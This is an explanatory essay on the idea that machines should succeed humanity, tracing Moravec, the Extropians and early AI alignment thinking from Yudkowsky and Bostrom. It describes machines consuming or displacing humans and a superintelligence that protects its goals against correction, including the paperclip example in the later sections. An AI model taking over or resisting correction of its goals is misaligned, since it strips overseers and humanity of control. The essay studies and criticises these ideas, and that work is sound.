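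The slow pace of the operation is part of the argument. At school Moravec had asked a sceptical classmate to imagine replacing human nerve cells one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and to say at what point the humanness would disappear. The lack of an obvious point suggests that the result would behave like the original. But a gradual change can still turn one thing into another, and Bernal's earlier proposal to replace brain cells gradually has the same problem. Moravec made it worse by proposing, as a compromise, that an emigrant could leave a copy on Earth, "psychologically modified to prefer staying". Both versions would remember having been her, but they can't both be the same person.

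Moravec offered a kind of resurrection to those who neither left nor uploaded. He expected machine intelligence to spread outward as a region of almost pure computation, which he called cyberspace, and to record what it consumed. Blair printed an excerpt from *The Age of Mind*, a book Moravec was then preparing, with calculations based on the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information fits in a given space. By these calculations, one human body could store a quadrillion individuals, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind. Preserving humanity would take up almost none of the machines' capacity. The people and animals they absorbed might carry on without noticing, as "living memories" in far more powerful minds.

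He told Platt that the machines could also reconstruct dead people by tracing the movements of atoms backwards in time. They would want to because we are their past, and they would be curious about us as we are about the origins of life. He reasoned that if they re-create our world many times, and the original happened at most once, then we are probably living in one of the copies.

All this requires that enough evidence of the past survives to reconstruct it, that a simulation of a person is that person, or at least someone who matters as much, and that the successors stay interested. Moravec remarked with amusement that they could save space by leaving out "the redundant stuff that isn't important". The successors would then decide which parts of human life were worth keeping.

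### From the first book to the second

*Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, on Moravec's website, describes *Robot* (1999) as an update and expansion of *Mind Children*. Since 1988, a computer had defeated the world chess champion and experimental vans had driven themselves across thousands of miles of public roads, so Moravec had more progress to cite. But he now predicted a later date for human-level machines than he had in *Mind Children*.

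The larger difference is in what he offered ordinary people. In 1988 he wrote that we would benefit for a while from the machines' labour, until they went off to seek their own fortunes and we, their aged parents, quietly faded away. The 1999 book proposes arrangements for people to live comfortably in an automated economy, a subject he had worked on in his 1993 and 1994 essays. But *Robots* (1999), an article about the book in The Futurist, reports his musing that robots might surpass us so far that we ended up like pets or animals in a nature reserve. Some people would upload themselves instead.

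*Robot* is also more speculative about the far future, in which the whole universe turns into an expanding sphere of computation. But biological humanity gives way to machines in both books, so the second is unlikely to persuade a reader who objected to the first.

### Why he approved

Moravec's best-known reason is parenthood. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) called intelligent machines "children of our minds" because they would develop out of us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. While promoting the book, he said that producing artificial offspring who surpass us completely was the most exalted role he could imagine for humanity. He rejected Platt's word "demise". He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. Philosophers can dispute the comparison, and even people who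 accept it would want to know how the machines would turn out.

Moravec answered that they would resemble us. He reasoned that even a superintelligence cannot see the future clearly, so it would be wise to avoid changing its most basic principles, which he called a constitution, even as it changed nearly everything else. He expected Exes descended from companies to retain much of corporate law and Exes descended from humans to remain decent, since nobody would choose to become a psychopath. Honesty would also benefit them, because immortal beings with enormous memories would know exactly who had cheated whom.

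This is probably the weakest part of his case. Reputation protects those whom others want to trade with, but the humans who stayed on Earth, whom he expected to be eaten, would have little to offer. The Exes might therefore treat one another well and still dismantle the Earth. He also wrote that constitutions would evolve by Darwinian selection, so decency would survive only as long as it helped those who had it compete.

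He also thought humans were badly suited to the modern world. "We have a Stone Age brain," he told Platt. It was made for villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, he said, but we live among millions of strangers and do work he compared to circus tricks. Moravec (1998) made the point more gently in *Escape Velocity*, a preview of the first chapter of *Robot*, where he wrote that our ancestral design is flexible enough for many of us to adapt. He thought that abandoning technology would starve most of the population, and that the remaining option was to speed up our own evolution by changing ourselves and building robot children suited to the new conditions.

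But Moravec's own pension plan, funded by robot taxes, would deal with much of this problem. He expected recipients to leave the big cities, give up work and return to "a comfortable tribalism", which he described as "paradise with plumbing". If people with Stone Age brains could be happy living that way by 2050, their discomfort in twentieth-century Pittsburgh is a reason to give them pensions rather than replace them.

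Moravec also argued that the change was inevitable. People like him might have a little influence, he said, but they were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not welcome this future, Moravec replied that they would get used to it. He also claimed that nobody would be forced, since customers could decide for themselves whether to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious. These two answers fit together poorly. If the outcome is inevitable, the choice means little, and a person who buys a robot to clean the floor has not agreed to the end of the species. At the close of *Mind Children*, he had thought humanity had more influence. He described evolution as a blind watchmaker, but wrote that we had acquired "partial sight" and could guide the watchmaker's hand "if we choose".

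Moravec gave two further reasons in conversation with Platt. One was that sooner or later we would face something we could not handle, such as a comet, an unstable sun or an incurable disease, and only radically changed beings would survive it. This is a decent argument for spreading beyond Earth, but the survival of those beings helps humanity only if they are in some sense us.

Moravec's other reason was boredom. He asked whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", when the universe must hold far more interesting stories. Platt suspected that this was his main motive, and it does seem to depend least on his other reasons. It is a judgement of impersonal value, and it would still hold if the machines turned out to be nothing like our children.

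### Weizenbaum and Penrose

Moravec had admirers, including the Extropians, but he appalled some critics. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In a debate that Moravec still remembered in 2026, Weizenbaum accused him of talking about the genocide of biological humanity. Moravec replied that no species lasts forever.

The comparison with Hitler is unfair in an important respect, because Moravec didn't propose killing anyone and wanted to give everyone a pension. But his reply didn't answer the charge, since no person lasts forever either, and that doesn't excuse murder. Weizenbaum was objecting to Moravec's cheerful forecast that machines would consume the remaining humans.

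Moravec's better reply, which he gave Platt, is that the machines would continue us, so nothing essential would die. That works only if they inherit what matters about us, and he seems to have had some doubts about how humans and machines would get along. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), a Chinese article about the *New York* interview, reports that he saw replacement as a natural change of generations, not an evil, but admitted that it could end in an Oedipal conflict, a reference to the Greek story in which Oedipus kills his father.

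Platt reports that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas in a long essay for *The New York Review of Books*. Penrose is better known for arguing that human understanding involves something no computer can reproduce. If he is right, the fourth step of the genetic takeover fails. Machines might still be powerful, but they could not take over everything that human minds do.

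Moravec replied to this kind of doubt in *Rise of the Robots*, without naming Penrose. He held that the brain's behaviour arises entirely from physical law and that computers can simulate physical law. He allowed that "brilliant people" could disagree, and said that if brains do have some ability that computers lack, engineers will eventually find a human or animal skill that robots cannot master even with more than enough computing power. He had seen no evidence of such a skill so far.

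This is a fair test of what machines can do, but not of whether they feel anything. Moravec expected consciousness to come with the third generation of robots, when a machine would carry a running model of itself and its surroundings. In his example, a robot explains that it put candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners and it likes to please its owner. To those who denied that any machine could be conscious, he answered that if a robot claimed to be conscious and behaved as if it were, nobody could prove otherwise. He may be right, but George Eliot's unconscious machines might have passed the same test. Someone deciding whether to welcome robots as heirs needs a positive reason to think they have experiences.

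## How did the early transhumanists take up the idea?

Moravec's warmest readers were the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts based mainly in California. They named themselves after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, which they used to mean intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) traces the group to late summer 1988, when Max More and a friend who went by T. O. Morrow produced 50 copies of a magazine called *Extropy*. More was an Englishman who had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. An email list followed in 1991 and a first conference in 1994. The Observer (1995) put the Extropians on its cover and described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians.

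### What the Extropians wanted

In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) set out seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, an open society, self-direction and rational thinking. He described humanity as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence" and wanted science to speed up our move to a posthuman condition.

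That sentence could have come from *Mind Children*, but most of the document is about what people can do to themselves. Max More wanted his readers to have longer lives, sharper minds and better-controlled emotions. He expected humans to evolve alongside their intelligent machines and finally absorb them in a "posthuman synthesis". He also stressed consent. Individuals would decide for themselves "in what ways to change or to stay the same", and Extropians would try to change other people only by example and argument.

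These principles seem to rule out replacing anyone against their will. They are less clear about what happens to a person who chooses to stay the same while her neighbours become a million times cleverer. More implied that there would be plenty for everyone, because he saw no shortage of resources and expected life to spread into space. Moravec expected the same expansion, but he thought the humans left on Earth would probably be consumed anyway.

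The Extropians also admired evolution, which made them receptive to Moravec. Krieger, Forste and colleagues wrote in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* that "selection must be allowed to take place for progress to occur". They were writing about people and ideas that fail under free competition, and they opposed the use of force. Still, someone who sees failing businesses this way may find it easier to see a failing species the same way.

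One member of the mailing list suggested that people who refused to change might find a quiet niche, since some species have hardly altered in hundreds of millions of years. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Re: Moravec article available* (2000) that we should count all the species alive 400 million years ago, very few of which are still around. He wrote that the chance of reaching such a niche "may be rather small".

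### Moravec among the Extropians

*Extropy* published Moravec's article *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1993), and the first Extropy Institute conference included his paper "The Age of Robots", the essay that describes four generations of robots and a pension from birth. More edited the conference proceedings, which contain the paper (pages 84 to 100). The conference took place at a Sheraton hotel in Sunnyvale on 30 April and 1 May 1994, according to an emailed party invitation, *PARTY: Pre-Extro I conference party* (1994).

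Krieger and colleagues listed *Mind Children* among ten books that covered the basics of Extropian thought, along with Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several members, called Moravec an Extropian "stalwart and hero". More and Vita-More (2013) later included his "Pigs in Cyberspace" in *The Transhumanist Reader*, their anthology of the movement's main texts.

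None of this shows that the Extropians agreed with Moravec about replacement. His abstract for the conference paper left room for disagreement. He wrote that, depending on your point of view, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. He did not say which description he preferred, as if the choice were a matter of taste, but the two differ on whether people alive at the time would still exist.

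Moravec could also be much harsher than the paper suggests. In 1993, the year he wrote it, he told the writer Mark Dery that the social and economic effects of robots were largely irrelevant, because people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Dery said he would not equate failed reptiles with people at the bottom of society, and Moravec replied, "But I would."

Goertzel, who reports this exchange, thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate. He still found Moravec's remarks hard to reconcile with More, who had written that the ideal Extropian would "exude benevolence". Goertzel thought this contradiction was the movement's core weakness and also a main source of its energy. Moravec's remarks are just as hard to reconcile with his own plan to give every human a comfortable retirement.

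### Meat or metal

In March 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published a cover story in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that humanity should give up biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics because they were too dangerous to develop. Before most members of the Extropian mailing list had read the article, one of them tried to work out what the group thought about the end of humanity.

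*Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), a post to an Extropian mailing list, said that no Extropian would welcome a biotech accident that killed everyone, or a world of mindless "grey goo" (runaway self-copying machines). It said list members accepted, however, that humanity might change greatly within a century and might become entirely nonbiological. It added that "Some extropians, like Moravec, go even further" and would not mind if no present-day humans survived, as long as robots and AIs we had made succeeded us.

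This is probably the clearest contemporary account of the split. The writer gave no numbers but treated Moravec's position as the one that went further, which suggests that it was a minority view. The group's definitions also suggest this. Krieger and colleagues define posthumans as life forms that "will have evolved from present-day humans", and an AI that had never been human would not obviously qualify.

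The writer had some sympathy with the minority, though. People who would never fight their own children to avoid being shoved off the Earth would fight their mind children, and to the writer this sounded like "mindless genetic programming talking".

Hal Finney, a programmer who later received the first Bitcoin transaction, made the case at more length the following January in *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea* (Finney, 2001). He wrote that "it doesn't matter that much whether our descendents are meat or metal". We already expect to die and be survived by our children, and he asked why being survived by our machines should be worse. He thought that if we honour the offspring of our bodies but fear the offspring of our minds, we must love our bodies and hate our minds.

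Finney's comparison assumes that we will die either way, and it is much less comforting if the machines kill us. That evening, in *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, Fehlinger (2001) pointed out that Moravec himself had painted "some pretty scary pictures" in *Robot*, where ordinary humans have to banish anyone who grows too powerful.

Joy thought that robots would in no sense be our children, and that a person downloaded into a machine was unlikely to remain the same person, or even human. If he was right, neither side of the split could have what it wanted. These doubts don't depend on his proposal to abandon whole fields of research, but the Extropians reacted mostly to the proposal. Reason's *Live from Extro 5* (2001) reported that nothing could have been better calculated to annoy them, and Extropy Institute's *Support our future* describes the 2001 conference as part of a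 "cultural counter-offensive".

### Becoming the machines

Most transhumanists wanted to become posthuman themselves. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Marvin Minsky (1994), a founder of AI research and of MIT's AI laboratory, explained how this might work. Bodies wear out, he wrote, and although medicine had raised the average lifespan, the maximum seemed stuck at about 115 years. Surgeons could already replace some organs, and he expected that they would eventually be able to replace the rest.

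The brain is harder to replace than other parts of the body. Minsky accepted that a person who swapped her brain for another would not survive, because she would lose the knowledge and processes that made her who she was. So he proposed improving brains in place. Engineers might first attach new devices through millions of tiny electrodes in the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. Later they would replace every part. He thought they could ignore most of the biological detail, since each system in an organism has evolved to be insensitive to most of the activity inside its smaller parts.

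Minsky wanted this mainly because humans learn so slowly. He cited Thomas Landauer's review of memory experiments, in which people never took in more than about 2 bits of lasting information per second over an extended period. Someone who kept that up for 12 hours a day for 100 years would learn about 3 billion bits, less than a compact disc held at the time. An artificial mind could think a million times faster than ours, so half a minute might seem as long to it as a year does to us.

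Minsky wrote that we would be "making ourselves into machines". He saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them" when asking whether machines would replace us, and preferred Moravec's idea of mind children. He concluded that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

But becoming a machine is different from having a machine for a child. By Minsky's own test, a new mind with different knowledge is a different person, however proud we are of it. He also asked how many mind children we should make, what they should know and who should decide their attributes, which are all questions about people other than ourselves. A reader could like the first half of the article, in which she lives for centuries, without agreeing to the second.

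When Minsky informally polled several audiences about his ideas, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, but his scientist friends said they could use many centuries. It worried him that so many people were resigned to dying, and he wondered whether they might be dangerous because they had little to lose. If the polls were even roughly representative, most people would decline his offer, and he did not discuss what would become of them.

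The inventor Ray Kurzweil described a less surgical merger. He told the 2001 Extropian conference, Reason reported, that tiny robots in the brain would connect it wirelessly to outside resources and multiply human intelligence by a million or more. He said that by 2040 the nonbiological part of a person's thinking would be so dominant that the biological part "won't be very important". In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he had already predicted that there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers by the end of the 21st century.

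If the multiplication works and the original brain carries on as before, that brain contributes about one millionth of the thinking. Kurzweil would say that the person has grown enormously, while a sceptic could say that a machine has taken over and kept a small piece of her. The change is gradual, as it was in Bernal's and Moravec's schemes, but in all three cases that doesn't settle whether the original person is still there at the end.

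The biophysicist Gregory Stock doubted that people would want the merger. In *The Last Human*, the first chapter of *Redesigning Humans*, Stock (2002) expected us to change ourselves by choosing and altering our children's genes. Our descendants might eventually differ so much from us that they were no longer human. He called this a "pseudoextinction" because the family line would continue, and he thought it "seems tame" compared with giving way to machines.

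Later in the book Stock argued that people would mostly keep their technology outside their bodies, where they could get much of the benefit without surgery on a healthy brain. He called such a person a "fyborg", short for functional cyborg. The word came from Alexander Chislenko, an Extropian who, as Goertzel remembered him, longed to plug his own brain into the Net.

Stock had a good answer to the forecast that everyone will merge with machines, since most people do avoid elective brain surgery. But that reluctance is no reason to think machines will stop improving. If people refuse to merge and AI advances anyway, unmodified humans will live beside independent machines far cleverer than they are. So if Stock was right about what people want, the successors are more likely to be machines that were never human.

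### Vinge's doubts

The transhumanists took their word for the turning point, "Singularity," from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, technological progress speeds up until humanity disappears, and the few people who missed the event cannot work out what happened. Krieger and colleagues describe this kind of Singularity as a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future.

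In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted that within thirty years we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named physical extinction as one possible outcome for humanity, and suggested thinking about how humans treat animals to imagine others.

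He thought competition made the Singularity unavoidable, though people might still influence how it began. His forecast expressed a good deal of dread and did not amount to approval.

Vinge also saw that superhuman intelligence could come from improving people instead of building AIs. He thought this might well be easier, and he recommended more research on it. But he noticed a problem with the long lives that transhumanists hoped for. A mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, and he asked how much fellow-feeling it would eventually have for the person it started as. If the answer is very little, even a perfectly successful enhancement ends with someone who is nearly a stranger to the original person, and the two sides of the Extropian split differed less than they seemed to.

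The FAQ also calculates when machines would catch up with the brain, based on how much computing power a company could buy for the cost of a human worker. Krieger and colleagues put the raw capacity of a brain at 10<sup>17</sup> bits per second. For the cost of hiring one engineer in 1998, a company could buy about 100 personal computers, with a combined capacity of about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second. The gap was about 50,000-fold, or roughly 16 doublings, and at two years per doubling it would close in about 32 years. The most common guess for the near edge of the Singularity was a little later, around 2035.

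Not everyone on the list accepted that the future beyond that date was unknowable. Finney (1998) suggested that we might be like ants beside the new intelligences and still predict some of what they did, as ants do with humans. However, being able to predict some human behavior does little to protect ants.

### De Garis and the artilect war

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, had been asking since about 1990 whether humans or machines should be the dominant species on Earth. He called the machines artilects, short for artificial intellects, and expected people to divide into "Cosmists," who would want to build them, and "Terrans," who would want to prevent it.

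Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, told the Extropian list about an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*. Moravec had imagined superintelligent beings leaving for space and ignoring the Earth for a while. De Garis thought the Cosmists would flee to space to build their artilects, the Terrans would come after them to destroy the project, and the Cosmists would need weapons as fast as possible. De Garis was then trying to evolve an artificial brain of a million neurons on reconfigurable chips, and Finney remarked that he had "a ways to go before his machines take over".

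de Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, gave each side a chapter. The Terrans' case is that nobody can be sure how such machines would treat us, so the only way to remove the risk is never to build them. Cosmists accept the risk because of what they would be creating. De Garis admitted to being torn but came down on the Cosmist side. The prospect of building godlike machines filled him with religious awe, he wrote, and moved him to carry on despite the terrible things that might follow.

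De Garis therefore differed from Moravec, who expected the machines to displace us and was content with that. De Garis was not sure humanity would be lost, but he was willing to risk it. We often admire people who risk their own lives for something they find magnificent, but he was risking everyone else's too, and he expected so many people to object that the resulting war would kill billions. None of More's principles seems to allow this.

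The Extropians who discussed his scheme in September 1999 did not readily side with the Cosmists. In *Artilects & stuff*, a member called den Otter quoted the forecast of war, agreed with it, and decided that he must be a Terran, "though it sounds a bit Luddite". Spike Jones asked which team suited someone who thought that artilects were very dangerous but could not be stopped forever, and that responsible people should therefore develop them carefully. In *Re: Artilects & stuff*, another member proposed the "Grown-Ups Team" for people who considered AIs extremely dangerous but still less dangerous than humans.

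The following year Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young Extropian and later a founder of AI alignment, dismissed both de Garis and Joy. He thought both seemed to enjoy looking concerned for television cameras, and he asked, "What planet did these guys grow up on?" He considered relinquishment as unrealistic as a war between Cosmists and Terrans.

### Does it matter what a mind is made of?

Whichever successor they preferred, most transhumanists agreed that running on silicon would not make a mind matter less. In a 2001 note, *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that substrate is morally irrelevant unless it affects a mind's functioning or consciousness, and he compared prejudice in favour of carbon to racism.

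Bostrom, who later became one of the best-known people warning about superintelligent AI, was not arguing for succession here. If, as his principle holds, a human and a machine with the same kind of mind matter equally, killing the human to make room for the machine is as bad as the reverse. An argument for replacement needs a further claim, for example that the machines would have better lives or that there would be many more of them.

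*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) similarly supported the well-being of all sentience, whether in artificial intellects, humans, posthumans or animals. The version that the board of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ adopted in 2009 keeps this commitment. Bostrom, More and den Otter all helped write the original. Den Otter called himself a Terran the next year, which was consistent with the declaration because a person can think that a conscious machine would deserve good treatment and also that building one is too dangerous.

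Concern for the rights of robots did not begin with the transhumanists. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) notes that the philosopher Hilary Putnam was writing about the "civil rights of robots" in 1964, and counts transhumanism as one of several influences on later research on AI rights.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected to the confidence with which his colleagues applied such ideas to computers. In his essay "Half a Manifesto", he attacked a set of beliefs that he called cybernetic totalism, including that people are nothing more than patterns of information, that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, and that computers will soon overwhelm us. Leitl (2000) pasted the essay into an email to the Extropians that September, *Lanier's losing his edge?*, and commented that Lanier was "not stupid" but had made several non sequiturs.

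One of Lanier's arguments applies directly to Moravec and Minsky, who both thought that a machine that behaved enough like a conscious being would persuade us that it was one. Lanier argued that if a judge cannot tell a computer from a person, the computer may have become more like a person, or the judge may have lowered his standards. He thought the second happened all the time, as when people in the United States borrowed money they didn't need to get better credit ratings from simple programs.

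The argument leaves open whether a machine could have an inner life, and Lanier did not claim otherwise. He was less convincing when he called the whole enterprise of AI an intellectual mistake and wrote that humans had shown no sign of being able to write software that could design its own successors.

Lanier imagined each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around the things that deserve rights and respect. He kept computers outside his own circle, partly for practical and political reasons, but he admitted that his decision ultimately rested on faith. Bostrom could have accepted nearly all of this, because his principle leaves open which machines are conscious.

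## Why did the founders of AI alignment reject it?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its makers, or humanity, intend. Much of it began among the transhumanists who read Moravec. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known early advocate, at first opposed the idea. As a teenager, he thought people should build a superintelligence as fast as they could and leave the moral questions to the machine.

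### Yudkowsky's early trust

In December 1998 Bostrom told Yudkowsky by email that he was not at all sure a superintelligence would be moral. He argued that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that a mind might recognise what is good without wanting to do it. He thought programmers should build in strong moral drives, preferably ones that highly value human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted an AI that would look for correct answers, with no particular set programmed in. Bostrom had added that, moral or not, we would want the machines to be kind to us and let us upload. Yudkowsky replied that making sure of this would be as immoral as torturing little children to death.

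Yudkowsky's reasons were better than that comparison suggests. At nineteen, he opposed specifying any goals for an AI because programmers might get the values wrong, and the machine would carry out their mistake. An AI ordered to preserve humans, but given too rigid a definition of "human", might keep people alive forever, forbid them to upload, and leave them screaming with boredom. He gave built-in constraints a 1% chance of producing a paradise, and a hundredth of that if people also had to put constraints on their own enhanced minds. The fear that a machine will follow a badly specified goal to the letter later became central to alignment.

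Yudkowsky did not share Moravec's cheerful expectation that machines would consume the people left on Earth. But he was prepared to let a superintelligence decide whether humans should survive, so he would have accepted succession if the machine had judged it right.

He later traced this confidence to his childhood. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of a series of 2008 essays about his own mistakes, he recalls his parents telling him that experience mattered more than intelligence. He decided that people who said such things did not understand intelligence. Working out his own ethics had taken a lot of thought, so it seemed obvious to him that a superintelligence would be supremely moral.

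By 1997 he also had an argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, and no choice is better than any other.
3. That case therefore drops out of the calculation, and we can act as if life has a meaning.
4. Humans have failed to agree on what the meaning is, so we need a superintelligence to find out.
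5. Building one is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is.

If *p* is the probability that life has a meaning, the advantage of building a superintelligence over not building one is

*p* × (value of building − value of not building) + (1 − *p*) × (0 − 0).

The second term is always zero, so Yudkowsky had an answer for anyone who feared that the machine would wipe out humanity. He could reply that either this was right, or nothing was right and there could be no objection to building the machine.

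He had assumed without noticing that "right" means whatever would compel any mind that understood it. That assumption implies that nothing matters if no argument could move every possible mind. Without it, things can matter a great deal to us even though no argument would make a machine care about them.

### How he changed his mind

*That Tiny Note of Discord* dates the first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was paying for his work, was probably one of them. For such people, the second term in the calculation is not zero. Yudkowsky thought this was a small flaw and tried to fix it by designing a fallback morality for the AI to use if pure logic gave it no motives. This made him think in detail for the first time about how to write a morality into a machine.

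He gave up the old view slowly. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how, in 2001, he treated "Friendly AI", his early name for an AI with good goals, as a contingency plan. He could admit a 10% chance, then a 20% chance, that he had been wrong and still want to start coding as soon as there was money.

His thinking changed while he was trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that restricts what can happen but does not think or evolve. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection and saw that all three were what he called optimization processes, which narrow the future to a small part of what is possible. An AI of this kind has a model that links actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. It steers towards whichever outcome ranks highest, and it can do this equally well whether the ranking is good or bad.

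In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky concludes that his 1997 design would certainly have wiped out humanity for no benefit, by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates this realisation to late 2002.

Nearly all of this history comes from Yudkowsky himself, who warns that his memory may be unreliable. He could not bear to reread his old writing, and people who had been there had already corrected him once. But the 1998 email confirms that he held the early view, and his later account matches what he wrote in 2004, that he had made the mistake at sixteen and taken until twenty to admit there was a problem. The order of his doubts is less certain than the fact that he changed his mind.

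### Why a small error could ruin everything

The argument that replaced his early view has four steps. The first is the point Bostrom had made in 1998, which he later named the orthogonality thesis in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will". It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake, so a brilliant machine could want nothing except paperclips.

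The thesis implies that a paperclip machine is possible, not that one is likely. An AI that learns from human writing may well pick up many human concerns. But if the thesis is true, nobody can rely on intelligence alone to produce good goals, as the young Yudkowsky did. Some philosophers think that anyone who really understands what is right has some motive to do it. If they are correct, the thesis needs amending, although a weak moral motive could still lose to a strong desire for paperclips.

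The second step is that human values have many parts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) writes them as a sum, U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub> + U<sub>3</sub> and so on, with a term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. If programmers give an AI ten commandments that roughly capture the first ten terms, the AI will disregard U<sub>11</sub> to U<sub>245</sub>, and it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. The number 245 is illustrative, and Yudkowsky says that human minds do not really run on such functions.

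The third step is that losing one part of human values can spoil the rest. The parts depend on one another, so dropping one of the 245 terms in the sum can do more damage than the loss of that term alone. A powerful optimizer will also sacrifice any amount of something it doesn't value for a small gain in something it does. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, our dislike of repetition. It finds the best experience it can and replays it forever.

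Suppose there is room for a million experiences, the best possible one is worth 10, and a million different ones would be worth 8 each on average. Someone who gets bored thinks repeating an experience adds nothing.

| Future | Value to a mind without boredom | Value to someone who gets bored |
|---|---|---|
| The best experience, a million times | 10 million | 10 |
| A million different experiences | 8 million | 8 million |

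The mind without boredom chooses the repeated experience because it gains 2 million by its own count, but by our count nearly all the value is lost. Even if each repeat kept a hundredth of its value, the repeated future would be worth only about 1% of the varied one.

A hedonist, who thinks only the pleasantness of each moment counts, would see nothing wrong with the left-hand column. So the example persuades only people who already think variety matters. That probably includes most of us, but some successionists judge the future by how much good experience it contains.

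A more practical objection is that any successful mind would need something like boredom, because a mind that never tries anything new will miss better options. Yudkowsky answers that efficient exploration is enough to find them. A mind can search until further searching is no longer worthwhile, and then repeat the best thing it found. The search might never end in a world that kept changing, or where rivals kept inventing things. But the mind would then be curious only because curiosity helped it win, and it need not enjoy exploring.

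Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that wants the feelings of discovery and love but does not care whether it has discovered anything or helped anyone. Another mind makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys, because it has no experiences. He admits he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

The fourth step is that the loss would be permanent. A mind judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. A paperclip machine would likewise refuse a pill that made it care about people, because it would then make fewer paperclips. If that machine controlled everything, nobody could correct it.

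Moravec relied on nearly the same premise. He expected superintelligent machines to protect their basic principles from change, and he found this reassuring because he assumed they would begin with decent ones. But machines that began with bad principles would protect those too. The argument is weaker if power stays divided among many minds with different flaws, since some might notice and resist the others' mistakes.

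*Value is Fragile* responds to people who think it bigoted to insist on human values. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could never share, and he thinks that is what the future looks like "if things go right". But if nobody passes on the values that make such a galaxy appealing to us, he expects something dull, such as a universe of paperclips.

### Asking humanity

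If programmers cannot write down everything people value, they could try to build a machine that works it out. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should carry out the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind. He explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. But the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, though his volition is to have box B, and a helpful machine would follow his volition.

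Extrapolating a volition means working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that nobody should kill from hatred and hopes to outgrow the feeling. The machine should not count the murder as something Fred wants. "Coherent" means that the machine acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree.

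Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable it is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person today. The machine would need more agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to steer it away from one. Our very alien future selves could therefore warn us off a mistake more easily than they could order us to do something we couldn't understand. Two days after writing these rules, he decided that they might not belong in the initial design.

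The procedure was meant only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated will could rewrite, replace or shut down. If some moral argument would persuade every human who heard it with an open mind, the machine would find it and act on it, even if it was an argument for handing the future to machines. In 1998 Yudkowsky had wanted a superintelligence to discover what was right and do it. By 2004 he wanted the answer to come from people, and he saw it as an advantage that humanity would never turn its destiny over to "an external god".

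Yudkowsky acknowledged that his proposal could go wrong. If 80% of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He decided against adding a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Instead, he considered a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. It is also unclear whether the wishes of billions of people would have much in common beyond staying alive.

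Whose wishes go into the procedure matters to a debate about successors. Yudkowsky started with the humans alive at the time and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. AI minds, too, would have been included only if those humans chose to include them.

### A future with nobody in it

Yudkowsky worried mostly about a single machine with the wrong goal. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) described how everything we value could disappear through ordinary competition, even if the survivors kept getting cleverer.

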